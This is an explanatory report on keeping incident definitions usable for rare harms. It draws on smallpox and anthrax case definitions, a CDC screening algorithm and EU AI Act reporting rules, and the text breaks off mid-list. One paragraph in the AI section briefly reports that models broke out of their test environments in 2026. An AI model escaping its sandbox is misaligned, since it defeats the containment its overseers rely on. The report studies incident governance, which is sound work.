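# Keeping incident definitions usable when serious AI harms are rare

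## What an incident definition does, and how it goes out of date

An incident definition is a written test for deciding whether an event counts as an instance of a particular danger. Health departments, nuclear regulators and, more recently, the governments that oversee AI companies all use them. When an event meets the definition, a fixed response follows, such as a hospital phoning the health department, a power plant notifying its regulator, or an AI company filing a report. The people whose job is to respond may never hear about an event that falls outside the definition.

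Officials who apply a definition every week find its faults quickly, because they keep meeting events that fit it badly. They don't get this practice with a dormant threat, which is possible and serious but has produced no or almost no events for years. Smallpox, for example, has not occurred naturally since the 1970s, but stocks of the virus still exist and an attack with it remains possible. A definition written for a dormant threat can go unused for decades, and nobody learns whether it still works until the next case arrives.

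### Case definitions and diagnoses

Public health officials call their version of this test a case definition. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes it as a set of uniform criteria for classifying and counting cases the same way everywhere. In *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, German, Lee and colleagues list the usual ingredients: symptoms, laboratory results, facts about person, place and time, a scale of certainty, and sometimes particular behaviors.

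CDC warns doctors not to use its case definitions to diagnose patients. A doctor is treating one sick person, must often act before the test results are in, and can revise the decision later. CDC's *Diagnosis and Evaluation* advises doctors to isolate a patient who may have smallpox, call in specialists, and keep treating any other likely illness in the meantime. An official who counts cases needs more rigid criteria, so that two patients with the same findings in different states are counted the same way.

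The US smallpox definition shows how the parts fit together. Its clinical description is a sudden fever of at least 101°F (38.3°C) followed by a rash of firm, deep-seated blisters, all at the same stage of development, "without other apparent cause." The definition also treats three unusual forms that do not fit this description (one with bleeding, one with flat lesions and one with no rash) as "clinically consistent" with smallpox. The laboratory criteria are narrower. Either a PCR test, which detects genetic material, must find variola virus DNA in a specimen from the patient, or CDC's own laboratory must isolate the virus and confirm it by PCR.

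Officials combine these criteria into three classes:

- A suspected case is a widespread blistering rash with a fever that began one to four days earlier.
- A probable case either meets the full clinical description, or has one of the unusual forms plus a known link to a confirmed case.
- A confirmed case either has laboratory proof, or meets the full clinical description and has a link to a case with laboratory proof.

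Officials can drop a suspected or probable case if another diagnosis fully explains the illness or if the right specimens test negative.

Some of these routes require a link to an earlier confirmed case, and no such case exists before the first patient. CDC uses this definition only after a first case and relies on a separate triage procedure until then.

The US smallpox definition dates from 2004. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, which approves such definitions, republished it in 2009, and the version dated 2010 is identical. It is still the national definition. Australia also issued its smallpox definition in 2004, but Communicable Diseases Network Australia's *Smallpox* (2019) records a later revision, which removed the word "credible" and gave more detail on what counts as a link between cases. The changes were small, but they show that an agency can revise a definition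 without waiting for a case.

### Measuring how well a definition works

Three numbers describe how well a definition performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves out, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged events that are true cases. Positive predictive value depends on the definition's wording and, as German and colleagues explain, on how common the condition is among the people being monitored.

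Suppose that 100,000 people with a fever and a rash see a doctor in one year, and that a definition of smallpox catches every case and excludes 99.9% of the other patients. If 1,000 of the patients have smallpox, the definition flags them and 99 others, so its positive predictive value is about 91%. If only one patient has smallpox the next year, the same definition flags that person and 100 others, and its positive predictive value falls to about 1%.

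CDC says laboratories should test for smallpox only in patients who already fit the clinical definition, because a positive result is probably false while no smallpox is known to exist. Even careful clinical criteria produce some false alarms. *Eczema Herpeticum and Clinical Criteria for Investigating Smallpox* (Boyd, Sperling and Norton, 2009) describes a patient who met CDC's criteria for high risk of smallpox but had a herpes infection of the skin.

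When there are no true cases, sensitivity is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, and positive predictive value is zero however good the definition is. Only specificity is still informative, because it can be measured from false alarms. Officials in charge of a dormant definition can therefore learn from experience that it is too loose, but not that it is too tight.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

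Outside medicine, an agency also has to decide whether an event must have caused harm to count as an incident. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) separate actual harm from plausible harm for the OECD, an intergovernmental organization whose definitions many governments borrow. They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm.

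A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Suppose a hospital program recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. The flaw is a hazard from the day the hospital installs the program. If a pharmacist notices the wrong dose in time, the event is a near miss, and so still a hazard. If the patient takes the drug and falls ill, the event is an incident.

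Other bodies define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts "near harm" events as incidents, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The database's totals and the OECD's therefore measure different things. The paper treats the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an unsolved problem.

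Whether a definition requires actual harm matters most when the harms are rare. If a law covers only actual disasters, its definition goes unused until one happens. A pre-harm trigger, a criterion that makes an event reportable before anyone is known to have been hurt, gives officials cases to practice on, but it also produces more reports about events that would not have caused harm.

### Four ways a definition decays

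A definition can go wrong while its text stays exactly the same, because its usefulness depends on things outside the text.

An incident definition depends on people who can recognize what it describes, and those people retire. Henderson (1998), in *Bioterrorism as a public health threat*, describes a smallpox outbreak in Yugoslavia in 1972, by Henderson's account 45 years after the country's previous case. A pilgrim came home from Mecca with a fever that nobody diagnosed. Two weeks later, 11 friends and relatives had a high fever and a rash. They saw different doctors, few of whom had ever seen the disease, and none made the correct diagnosis. Doctors first recognized smallpox four weeks after the pilgrim fell ill, when 150 more people were already infected. In the end, 175 people caught it and 35 died. The textbook description of smallpox was accurate. However, one patient, a teacher who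 infected 38 others, had the bleeding form, which even experts find hard to identify.

Written descriptions only partly replace this experience. *The Diagnosis of Small-Pox* (1902) said that many practitioners knew the disease only from descriptions that were probably based on the most severe cases, while partly vaccinated patients had mild cases that looked like chickenpox. The gap still appeared in the survey reported in *Knowledge and preparedness of healthcare providers towards bioterrorism*, where only 47.2% of respondents could identify the feature that distinguishes a smallpox rash from a chickenpox rash: smallpox lesions concentrate on the face and limbs.

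The way a definition uses laboratory tests can also change, so patients with identical results could be classified differently depending on the year. This has happened with the US definition of anthrax, a bacterial disease that is rare in people. In the version that CDC (2010) published, finding lethal factor (a component of the anthrax toxins) in a patient's blood made a case only probable. In the current CDC definition, which is based on a 2024 position statement, the same finding can confirm a case. Staining tissue for traces of the bacterium could confirm a case in 2010 but now supports only a probable one.

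When a disease is common, a mismatch between the tests and the definition soon shows up in the statistics. *Campylobacter* is a frequent cause of food poisoning, and many laboratories have adopted quick tests that detect it without growing it in a culture. *Incidence and Trends of Infections with Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food* reports that confirmed infections in 2016 were significantly below the average of the previous three years. Adding the infections found only by the quick tests turned this fall into a slight rise, too small to be statistically significant. Such figures show that the definition needs attention, but a disease with no cases doesn't produce them.

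The look-alikes that cause false alarms also change. *Think outside the pox* (Frederick, Govind and Castellino, 2023) describes a man who entered a Dallas hospital in August 2022 with a fever and more than 1,000 skin lesions. Doctors suspected mpox, which is caused by a relative of the smallpox virus, and started him on an antiviral drug. Laboratory tests showed chickenpox. The suspicion was reasonable, given that Dallas County confirmed 847 mpox infections between June and November 2022, compared with 38 confirmed and probable chickenpox cases in all of 2021. Vaccination had cut chickenpox in the United States by 97% over 25 years, so recently trained doctors had seen little of it.

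This matters for smallpox because a doctor can apply the phrase "without other apparent cause" correctly only if they know what the other causes currently are. CDC's guidance for doctors who suspect smallpox mentions mpox, and suggests asking about contact with exotic or ill animals and about travel to Central or West Africa. But in the 2022 outbreak, as Frederick and colleagues note, mpox spread mainly through sexual networks, so many of those patients could have answered no to both questions.

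Finally, the threat can take a new form, or investigators can discover a form that the definition left out. The 2010 anthrax definition named only one species, *Bacillus anthracis*, but some related bacteria make the same toxins and cause much the same illness. In metalworkers, they can cause a severe pneumonia called welder's anthrax. *Welder's Anthrax Treated with Obiltoxaximab* reports a case in Louisiana in September 2024, after eight earlier ones in Louisiana and Texas, six of them fatal. A culture of these related bacteria did not confirm a case of anthrax under the 2010 wording, but it does under the current wording, and welder's anthrax now has its own entry.

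A few people still get anthrax, and each case can reveal a fault in the definition, but there are no smallpox cases to test the smallpox definition. The US smallpox definition could still be right even though it has not changed since 2004, because the virus has not been circulating and the old description of the illness probably still fits. But the doctors who would use it, the tests available to them and the other rashes they might confuse with smallpox have changed a good deal.

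### What carries over to AI

All four kinds of decay have counterparts in AI. Staff who handled an earlier failure move on, monitoring tools improve, and new kinds of ordinary software fault or human misuse come to resemble the event of interest. New forms of the threat may be the biggest problem. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a technology-based classification designed before the transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models) would now put most incidents under "other."

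A laboratory test can confirm smallpox by finding variola DNA, and two competent laboratories should agree on the result. No equivalent test shows that an AI system caused a harm. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened from logs, the system's permissions and the decisions of the people around it, and some of those records may not exist. Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people can classify the same AI incident differently even when they have the facts. A "confirmed" AI incident is therefore closer to the finding of an accident inquiry than to a positive PCR test.

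AI incidents are also harder to count than cases of disease. In medicine the unit is a patient. Under the anthrax definition, a person who is infected again counts a second time only after finishing treatment, having a new exposure and meeting the laboratory criteria again. AI has no obvious unit. If one faulty model gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people through 50 products, the total could be one incident, 50 or 1,000. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsettled questions.

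The smallpox definition has lasted more than 20 years partly because the virus stayed the same. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and the new ones can do things that the people who wrote a definition had no reason to consider. Reviewing a definition every five or ten years might be enough for a disease, but could miss several generations of AI systems.

Serious AI harms also differ in how rare they are. By December 2026 there had been repeated reports of models breaking out of their test environments. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) describes events at Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI from that year alone, although *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told its model to try. No investigation had established that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, had caused a mass-casualty event. A definition that covers breakouts is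 roughly like the anthrax definition, because it can be tested against real events as they occur. A definition of AI-caused mass casualties is in a worse position than the smallpox definition, which could at least be based on records of real patients.

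## How strict a definition should be before the first case

An agency defining a dormant threat has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for a better chance of catching the first real case. A loose definition catches nearly every real case, along with many false alarms. Making it stricter removes most of the false alarms but also excludes some real cases. The better choice depends on how rare the threat is and how much harm a missed case would do.

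### Why rarity favors a strict definition

Suppose doctors apply the definition of a hypothetical disease to a million patients, and the definition has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | One true case per million patients | One true case per hundred patients |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1 | 10,000 |
| True cases flagged (on average) | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | 990 |
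| Share of flagged patients who are true cases | about 0.09% | about 90% |

At one case per million, officials must investigate about 1,100 flagged patients for every true case they find.

The general formula for positive predictive value (PPV) uses the sensitivity (Se), the specificity (Sp) and the share of patients who really have the disease (p):

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

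With the figures above, most flagged patients are true cases only if more than about one patient in 900 has the disease.

When the disease is rare, loosening the definition also adds far more false alarms for each extra case found. Suppose officials rewrite the definition so that it catches every true case, but its specificity falls to 99%. At one case per hundred patients, the new version finds 1,000 more true cases and adds about 8,900 false alarms, or roughly nine for each extra case. At one case per million, it finds an average of 0.1 more true cases and adds about 9,000 false alarms, or about 90,000 for each extra case.

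Seward (2002) made a similar calculation for smallpox in *Rash Illness Evaluation*, a set of CDC training slides. The United States would have an estimated one million cases of chickenpox that year, so if doctors mistook one in every thousand for smallpox, they would raise 1,000 false alarms. Seward warned that the public health system could not handle thousands of them. Chickenpox has since become much rarer, so the same rate of mistakes would now cause far fewer false alarms, although many other illnesses cause similar rashes.

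### Pre-event and post-event definitions

CDC uses one definition of smallpox while no case is known and another after the first case. According to its *Smallpox Case Definitions*, the pre-event definition is meant to help recognize the first case without causing too many false alarms, disrupting health services or increasing public anxiety. It therefore covers only the classic form of the disease and leaves out the bleeding, flat and rashless forms.

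Before smallpox was eradicated, the classic form made up about 90% of cases in people who had never been vaccinated and about 70% in people whose old vaccination no longer fully protected them, according to CDC. Even if every doctor applied the definition perfectly, it would therefore miss roughly one case in ten in the first group and three in ten in the second.

CDC's limit on laboratory testing also helps prevent false alarms. Seward explains that if laboratories test enough patients who do not fit the definition, they will eventually get a false positive, with extremely serious consequences.

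Something similar happened on a small scale with mpox in 2022. *Orthopoxvirus Testing Challenges for Persons in Populations at Low Risk* (Minhaj, Petras and colleagues, 2022) describes three US patients with unusual rashes, no known link to another case and a false-positive test. One was a woman about to give birth, whose rash probably came from bed bugs. After the test, officials advised her to avoid skin contact with her newborn and to delay breastfeeding, and doctors gave the baby an experimental antibody treatment. Another patient was an infant visiting from abroad. Health workers vaccinated 19 of the infant's contacts, and the family delayed their return home by about four weeks. These false positives occurred even during an outbreak with about 20,000 US cases, because mpox was still very unlikely in these patients.

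A single laboratory-confirmed case of smallpox would count as an outbreak, and officials would then switch to the wider post-event definition, which has suspected, probable and confirmed classes. A looser definition makes more sense by then because a suspicious rash is much more likely to be smallpox. The mpox outbreak gives some idea of how well a screen can work once cases exist. *Separating the rash from the chaff* (Lazarus, Green and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a computer tool that advised doctors which patients with rashes to test. Among 668 patients, 35% of those it flagged for testing were positive, and 99% of the others tested negative.

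For several years, the United States had two official post-event definitions of smallpox, one stricter than the other. Under the national definition of 2004, a suspected case needed a widespread rash of blisters or pustules. CDC's smallpox response plan accepted any rash that followed one to four days of fever. CDC's *2004 Case Definition* (2004) described the response plan's version as more sensitive and less specific. The page still carried this description in January 2008.

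The difference could have mattered early in an illness. A smallpox rash begins as flat spots and small bumps, and in the case Seward illustrates, blisters appeared only around the fourth day. A patient on the second day of the rash could have been a suspected case under the response plan but not under the national definition. There are reasons to have both definitions, since officials deciding whom to isolate need to act earlier than officials compiling national statistics. But two health departments could have reported different totals for the same outbreak. No outbreak occurred, so we don't know how much confusion this would have caused.

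### The smallpox rash algorithm

Hutchins, Marin and colleagues (2003) report that after the 2001 anthrax attacks, doctors who knew little about smallpox requested tests for patients who did not need them. CDC responded by turning its pre-event definition of smallpox into a step-by-step algorithm and printing it on a poster for hospitals and clinics. It reissued the poster in November 2024 (CDC, 2024).

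The procedure starts when a patient has a sudden, widespread rash of blisters or pustules. Staff isolate the patient, and a doctor then checks three major criteria:

- The patient had a fever of at least 101°F (38.3°C) one to four days before the rash, with at least one other symptom: exhaustion, headache, backache, chills, vomiting or severe abdominal pain.
- The blisters or pustules are deep-seated, firm, round and clearly bounded.
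- On any one part of the body, such as the face or an arm, they are all at the same stage.

There are also five minor criteria: the rash is densest on the face and the ends of the limbs; it began in the mouth or on the face or forearms; the patient looks gravely ill; each stage of the rash lasts one or two days; and the palms or soles have lesions.

The doctor uses these criteria to put the patient into one of three groups, and each group has its own response.

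| Risk of smallpox | Criteria | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| High | All three major criteria | Gets an urgent specialist opinion. If the specialist agrees, treats the patient as a probable case and a public health emergency, and calls CDC, which arranges smallpox testing. Other laboratory tests wait until smallpox has been ruled out. |
| Moderate | The fever criterion plus one other major criterion, or the fever criterion plus at least four minor ones | Gets an urgent specialist opinion and tests for chickenpox and other likely illnesses. |
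| Low | No fever before the rash, or the fever criterion plus fewer than four minor ones | Tests for chickenpox if the diagnosis is uncertain, and otherwise treats the patient as usual. |

The fever criterion matters most, because a patient without it is classified as low risk however much the rash looks like smallpox. The low-risk description also overlaps with the other two. For example, a patient who meets all three major criteria but only two minor ones fits both the high-risk and low-risk descriptions, so doctors need to check the high-risk criteria first.

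Under CDC's *Acute, Generalized Vesicular or Pustular Rash Illness Testing Protocol*, if tests on a moderate-risk patient find no other cause, the doctor checks that the specimens were good enough and examines the patient again. If there is still no diagnosis, the patient moves up to the high-risk group.

The same protocol has a second safeguard for patients at low or moderate risk. If the usual tests are negative, the laboratory runs two more for orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. One detects any orthopoxvirus, and the other is designed to detect those other than smallpox. If only the first is positive, the cause could be a laboratory error, an unknown virus or a mild form of smallpox in a vaccinated person. The laboratory must then consult CDC before testing specifically for smallpox. This process could still detect a case that the first criteria missed, as long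 as the doctor sent a specimen.

### Testing the algorithm without any smallpox

Early in the algorithm's use, between January 2002 and May 2003, CDC's telephone line for health departments with suspicious cases took 36 calls. The algorithm classified none of the patients as high risk, four as moderate risk and 32 as low risk. Seward, who covers the first 23 calls, says that more than half of those patients had chickenpox. Two of them died, including one in the low-risk group, so a low risk of smallpox did not mean that a patient was safe.

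Hutchins, Sulemana and colleagues then tested the procedure in 12 hospitals in six states (*Performance of an algorithm for assessing smallpox risk among patients with rashes*). They screened 26,747 patients with rash-like conditions, 3.5% of all admissions. Only 89 had the sudden, widespread rash of blisters or pustules that the algorithm is meant for, and 73 of them took part. Doctors or study staff rated 72 of these patients low-risk, one moderate-risk and none high-risk. On discharge, 55 of the 73 had a diagnosis of chickenpox or another illness caused by the same virus.

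The study concluded that the algorithm is highly specific. The result supports this, although 73 patients is a small group. If the true rate of false alarms among such patients were 4%, a study of this size would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding no false alarms. But the rash is so uncommon, at about 1.2 cases per 10,000 admissions, that even a 4% rate would mean only about five false alarms per million admissions. Much of the specificity comes from the first step, which excludes nearly everyone before the doctor looks at the detailed criteria.

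The study could not measure sensitivity, because none of the patients had smallpox. A procedure that rated every patient low-risk would also have caused no false alarms, so the results could not have distinguished it from the algorithm. Any estimate of how many true cases the algorithm would catch has to come from old descriptions of the disease.

Where a disease still occurs, researchers can measure both kinds of error. *Enhancing case definitions for surveillance of human monkeypox* did this with patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Swollen lymph nodes were present in 85% of the patients with mpox, but their absence correctly excluded only 30% of the others. Being too ill to leave bed had the opposite pattern, with a sensitivity of 29% and a specificity of 90%. Officials can use numbers like these to see what they would lose by adding or dropping a criterion. For smallpox, they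 can't run this check on new patients.

One published false alarm also depended on how doctors read the criteria. Boyd and colleagues rated a herpes patient high-risk even though he did not have a fever of 101°F until after his treatment began. His temperature was dangerously low for much of his hospital stay, and they argued that this was as serious a sign as a fever and should satisfy the first major criterion. A doctor who applied the criteria literally would have rated him differently.

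### The cases a strict definition misses

In a text that State of Connecticut (2002) reprinted for doctors, CDC said it had chosen specificity over sensitivity for its smallpox definition, and that the definition would not detect two of the most dangerous forms of the disease. In hemorrhagic smallpox, the patient bleeds into the skin and internally, and doctors can mistake the illness for a severe bacterial infection of the blood. In flat smallpox, the lesions stay soft and velvety instead of becoming firm blisters. Both forms are highly infectious and often fatal. Doctors might never apply the algorithm to a patient with either form, because it begins with a rash of blisters or pustules.

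The definition can also miss the milder illness that smallpox causes in some vaccinated people. Seward told doctors that CDC accepted these limits. Even a classic first case would probably go undiagnosed until the fourth or fifth day of the rash, and an atypical one would probably be missed.

Smallpox outbreaks show how serious such a miss can be. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945, 30 of which had detailed records. Doctors recognized the first patient's illness as smallpox in all nine outbreaks that began with a typical case, but in only three of the 13 that began with an atypical, usually milder case and two of the six that began with a hemorrhagic case. The median outbreak had three cases and one death when doctors recognized the first case, and 27.5 cases and six deaths when they did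 not.

Typical cases started only nine (32%) of the 28 outbreaks in which the form of the first case was known, far below CDC's 70% or 90%. This is partly because most of the first patients had caught smallpox while traveling, and most countries required travelers to be vaccinated. The outbreaks with detailed records also tended to be larger, so they may overrepresent first cases that doctors missed. Still, a definition written to find the first case has to suit the likely first patients, who may differ from smallpox patients in general.

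Bhatnagar and colleagues expect that a first case today would be much more likely to be typical, because few people have been vaccinated recently. That is a good argument for CDC's choice. They also warn that an attacker could use a strain selected or engineered to be more virulent or contagious. If such a strain also caused different symptoms, the old shares would be a poor guide.

These outbreaks do not prove that a looser definition would have saved lives. Doctors missed the atypical cases before CDC's algorithm existed, because the illness was hard to recognize. A broader definition helps only if someone thinks of smallpox.

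### When one missed case could be catastrophic

If a missed case could cause enough harm, even a very large number of false alarms may be worth investigating. In the illustrative example above, the looser definition produced 90,000 false alarms for each extra case it caught. If each false alarm cost $10,000 to investigate, finding that case would cost $900 million. A large smallpox outbreak could easily cost more. Henderson recounts that during the 1972 outbreak, Yugoslavia vaccinated 20 million people and isolated about 10,000 for two weeks or more, while neighboring countries closed their borders.

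But counting every false alarm as the same fixed amount of harm leaves out some of the damage. Boyd and colleagues cite seven incidents in which a single patient with a suspicious rash led a hospital to close or to send emergency patients elsewhere. The harm from each alarm can also depend on how many others there are. Thousands at once could delay the investigation of a real case, and doctors who had seen many false alarms might stop reporting.

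Another argument for a strict definition is that smallpox spreads. A first patient whom the definition misses will probably infect other people, most of whom should develop the classic form. In the outbreaks that Bhatnagar and colleagues studied, an unrecognized first patient infected a median of five others. If each of the five had an independent 90% chance of developing classic smallpox, the chance that none would is one in 100,000. At 70%, it is about one in 400. On this view, a strict definition rarely prevents detection but delays it by one round of infection, or about two weeks.

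The historical record is less reassuring than this calculation. In Yugoslavia, doctors missed all 11 cases in the second round. Across the detailed outbreaks, those with an unrecognized first case lasted a median of three rounds, compared with one for the rest. The argument also depends on investigators getting another chance to detect the threat. Some AI-caused disasters might do all their damage in a single event, and the case for a looser definition is stronger for those.

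The European Union's definition of smallpox is looser than CDC's pre-event one. The wording in HPSC's *Case definition*, from Ireland's national disease surveillance center, accepts the classic form or any of four atypical forms: hemorrhagic, flat, without a rash, or milder. A patient who meets only the clinical criteria is usually a "possible case." The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/945* (2018) explains that this category, which it uses for many diseases, has high sensitivity and low specificity by design.

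ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, recorded no possible, probable or confirmed cases of smallpox in 2019, when 25 countries were using the EU definition, although such a loose definition might be expected to produce a steady stream of false alarms. Doctors may apply a stricter test of their own and report only patients who might really have smallpox, or they may rarely think about the definition at all. The totals fit either explanation, so they are weak evidence that a loose definition takes little work to use.

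### A loose screen followed by a strict test

An agency can use more than one definition. It can start with a loose screen that is quick and easy to apply to pick out events that deserve a second look, then apply a strict test before it responds in full.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a first screen catches 99% of true cases and excludes 99% of other patients, and that a second test, given to everyone the screen flags, catches 95% of true cases and excludes 99.9% of the rest. Among a million patients with one true case, the screen flags about 10,000 people. The second test reduces them to about 11, and the true case has a 94% chance of being among them. The single definition at the start of this section had a 90% chance of catching the case and produced about 1,000 false alarms.

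This works only if the two steps tend to make different mistakes. Discussing the false mpox results, Minhaj and colleagues explain that a negative specimen can pick up traces of virus from other specimens in the same laboratory. Retesting the same contaminated extract could repeat the error. CDC therefore advised laboratories to retest using a fresh extract from the specimen when the first result showed very little viral DNA and the patient had no known risk of mpox.

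The response to the first step also has to be mild. One of the three patients was a schoolchild who had played a contact sport while they had the rash. Officials isolated the child and vaccinated the family, but waited for the second test before vaccinating teammates. The test was negative, so the teammates never needed the vaccine. In the newborn's case, the most intrusive measures began before further tests cast doubt on the diagnosis.

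A second step can test for a common explanation instead of the feared disease. Boyd and colleagues first examined cells from their herpes patient's rash under a microscope, a quick test that pointed to a herpesvirus, and they began treatment within minutes. Testing for a common explanation avoids a false positive for smallpox, but the result can still be wrong. A second rapid test on the same patient identified the chickenpox virus, but later tests showed that the cause was herpes simplex. Confusing two mild diseases does little harm, but a false positive for chickenpox in a patient with smallpox could end the investigation.

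A second test can't catch a case that the first screen excluded. CDC's algorithm has two steps, but the first is so strict that most patients with flat or hemorrhagic smallpox would never reach the laboratory. The agency could let more of them through by asking doctors to phone about any severely ill patient with a fever and an unexplained rash, while keeping its strict rules on smallpox testing. Calls would increase, but the line received only about two a month in its early years, so there was probably room for a somewhat looser first step.

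## What counts as a serious AI incident in current law

The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which governments report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), have two kinds of trigger. The first is a list of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype of the virus. A government must notify WHO of even a single case.

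The second trigger covers everything else. Officials ask four questions about an event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment. A single case of some diseases, such as cholera and yellow fever, is not automatically notifiable, but officials must always ask the four questions about it.

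The list is quick to apply and leaves little room for argument, but it covers only dangers that people foresaw. Before 2005 the regulations had only a list, which had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, which appeared in China in late 2002, was not on it. The four questions can cover a new disease, although two officials may answer them differently.

The main AI laws define serious incidents almost entirely by listing certain harms or events, and companies have no duty to report anything else, however strange or alarming. Most of the listed entries apply only after someone has been hurt or something has been damaged. By contrast, a single case of smallpox must be reported because an outbreak could follow. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticize both the EU and California for this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

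### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as some safety components of products.

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

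- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

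The EU AI Act does not define "incident" or explain how much harm is serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes answers for high-risk systems. It defines failure broadly, so a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy or a temporary outage can count. Under the draft, a failure caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it.

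An AI system can also cause harm indirectly, for example by misreading a medical scan that a doctor then relies on to choose the wrong treatment. But the draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors, or from misuse that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This exclusion could matter a great deal, because after an accident a company can often argue that the user did something unexpected.

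The four kinds of harm have very different thresholds. The threshold for harm to health is fairly low. A single person's hospital stay can meet it, as can a temporary impairment of a bodily function or a serious psychological illness. The Commission adapted this list from its guidance on medical devices, so it has some history of use.

The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft's signs of irreversibility include contaminated water, records that nobody can reconstruct, and a substation that would take years to replace. An AI failure that blacked out a region for three days but left the equipment intact would probably not meet this criterion, though it could still count as a serious incident if someone died. The operator might have to report the blackout under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which covers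 incidents that have caused or could cause severe disruption.

The criterion for fundamental rights is the only one without the word "serious." Read literally, it could cover a hiring system's rejection of a single applicant because of her ethnicity. The Commission proposes a narrower reading, under which providers would report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighborhoods. The Commission wants to spare authorities reports that need no action, but the narrower reading will also miss some infringements that authorities should act on.

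The main test for property damage is whether it leaves something unusable for its intended purpose. The draft adds that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is a strange minimum because it amounts to only a few euros for a bicycle. Providers would also consider the property's cultural importance and the effect on people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, the draft uses criteria from existing EU law, including how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is.

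### Deadlines for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act sets the deadlines. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest it can report is:

- two days after learning of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
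- 10 days after learning of an incident in which someone died
- 15 days after learning of any other serious incident

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement," a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Under the draft guidance, the provider has to report such a breach only if it is also a serious incident.

A provider can send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later. If a provider can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible, the European Commission wants it to report anyway. This works somewhat like the suspected and probable classes in the smallpox definition, which also let officials hear about an event before anyone has proved what it was.

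Some systems are partly or wholly exempt from Article 73. Providers of AI in medical devices must report only infringements of fundamental rights under it, so regulators would normally learn of a death caused by a faulty diagnostic system through the rules on medical devices. The same limit applies to some other providers that already have equivalent reporting duties. Article 73 does not cover AI safety components in cars, trains or aircraft, which have their own EU laws.

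The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. If an unreleased system did something dangerous in a company's own laboratory, the company would therefore have no duty to report it under Article 73.

### Whether the EU duty has started

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The delay covers only the first three sections of the AI Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) concludes more generally that obligations the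 amendments do not specifically address keep their old dates.

The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so providers must report incidents involving a category that does not yet fully apply. Another amended article exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their designs change significantly afterward. These provisions suggest that few companies will have to report anything under Article 73 before December 2027.

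The regulation also changes who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. The AI Office then passes the information to the country where the company is based.

The guidance is also behind schedule. Article 73 required the Commission to issue the guidance by August 2, 2025, but it published only a draft, on September 26, and took comments until November 7. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), expected the final version to apply from August 2, 2026. At the end of May 2026, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still included only the draft, and no final version seems to have followed.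 The narrow reading of the rights criterion and the 5% minimum for property damage are therefore still proposals.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) sets a separate duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots, which the Act calls general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay," but the Article gives no number of days. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone this duty, and the draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover it.

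The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
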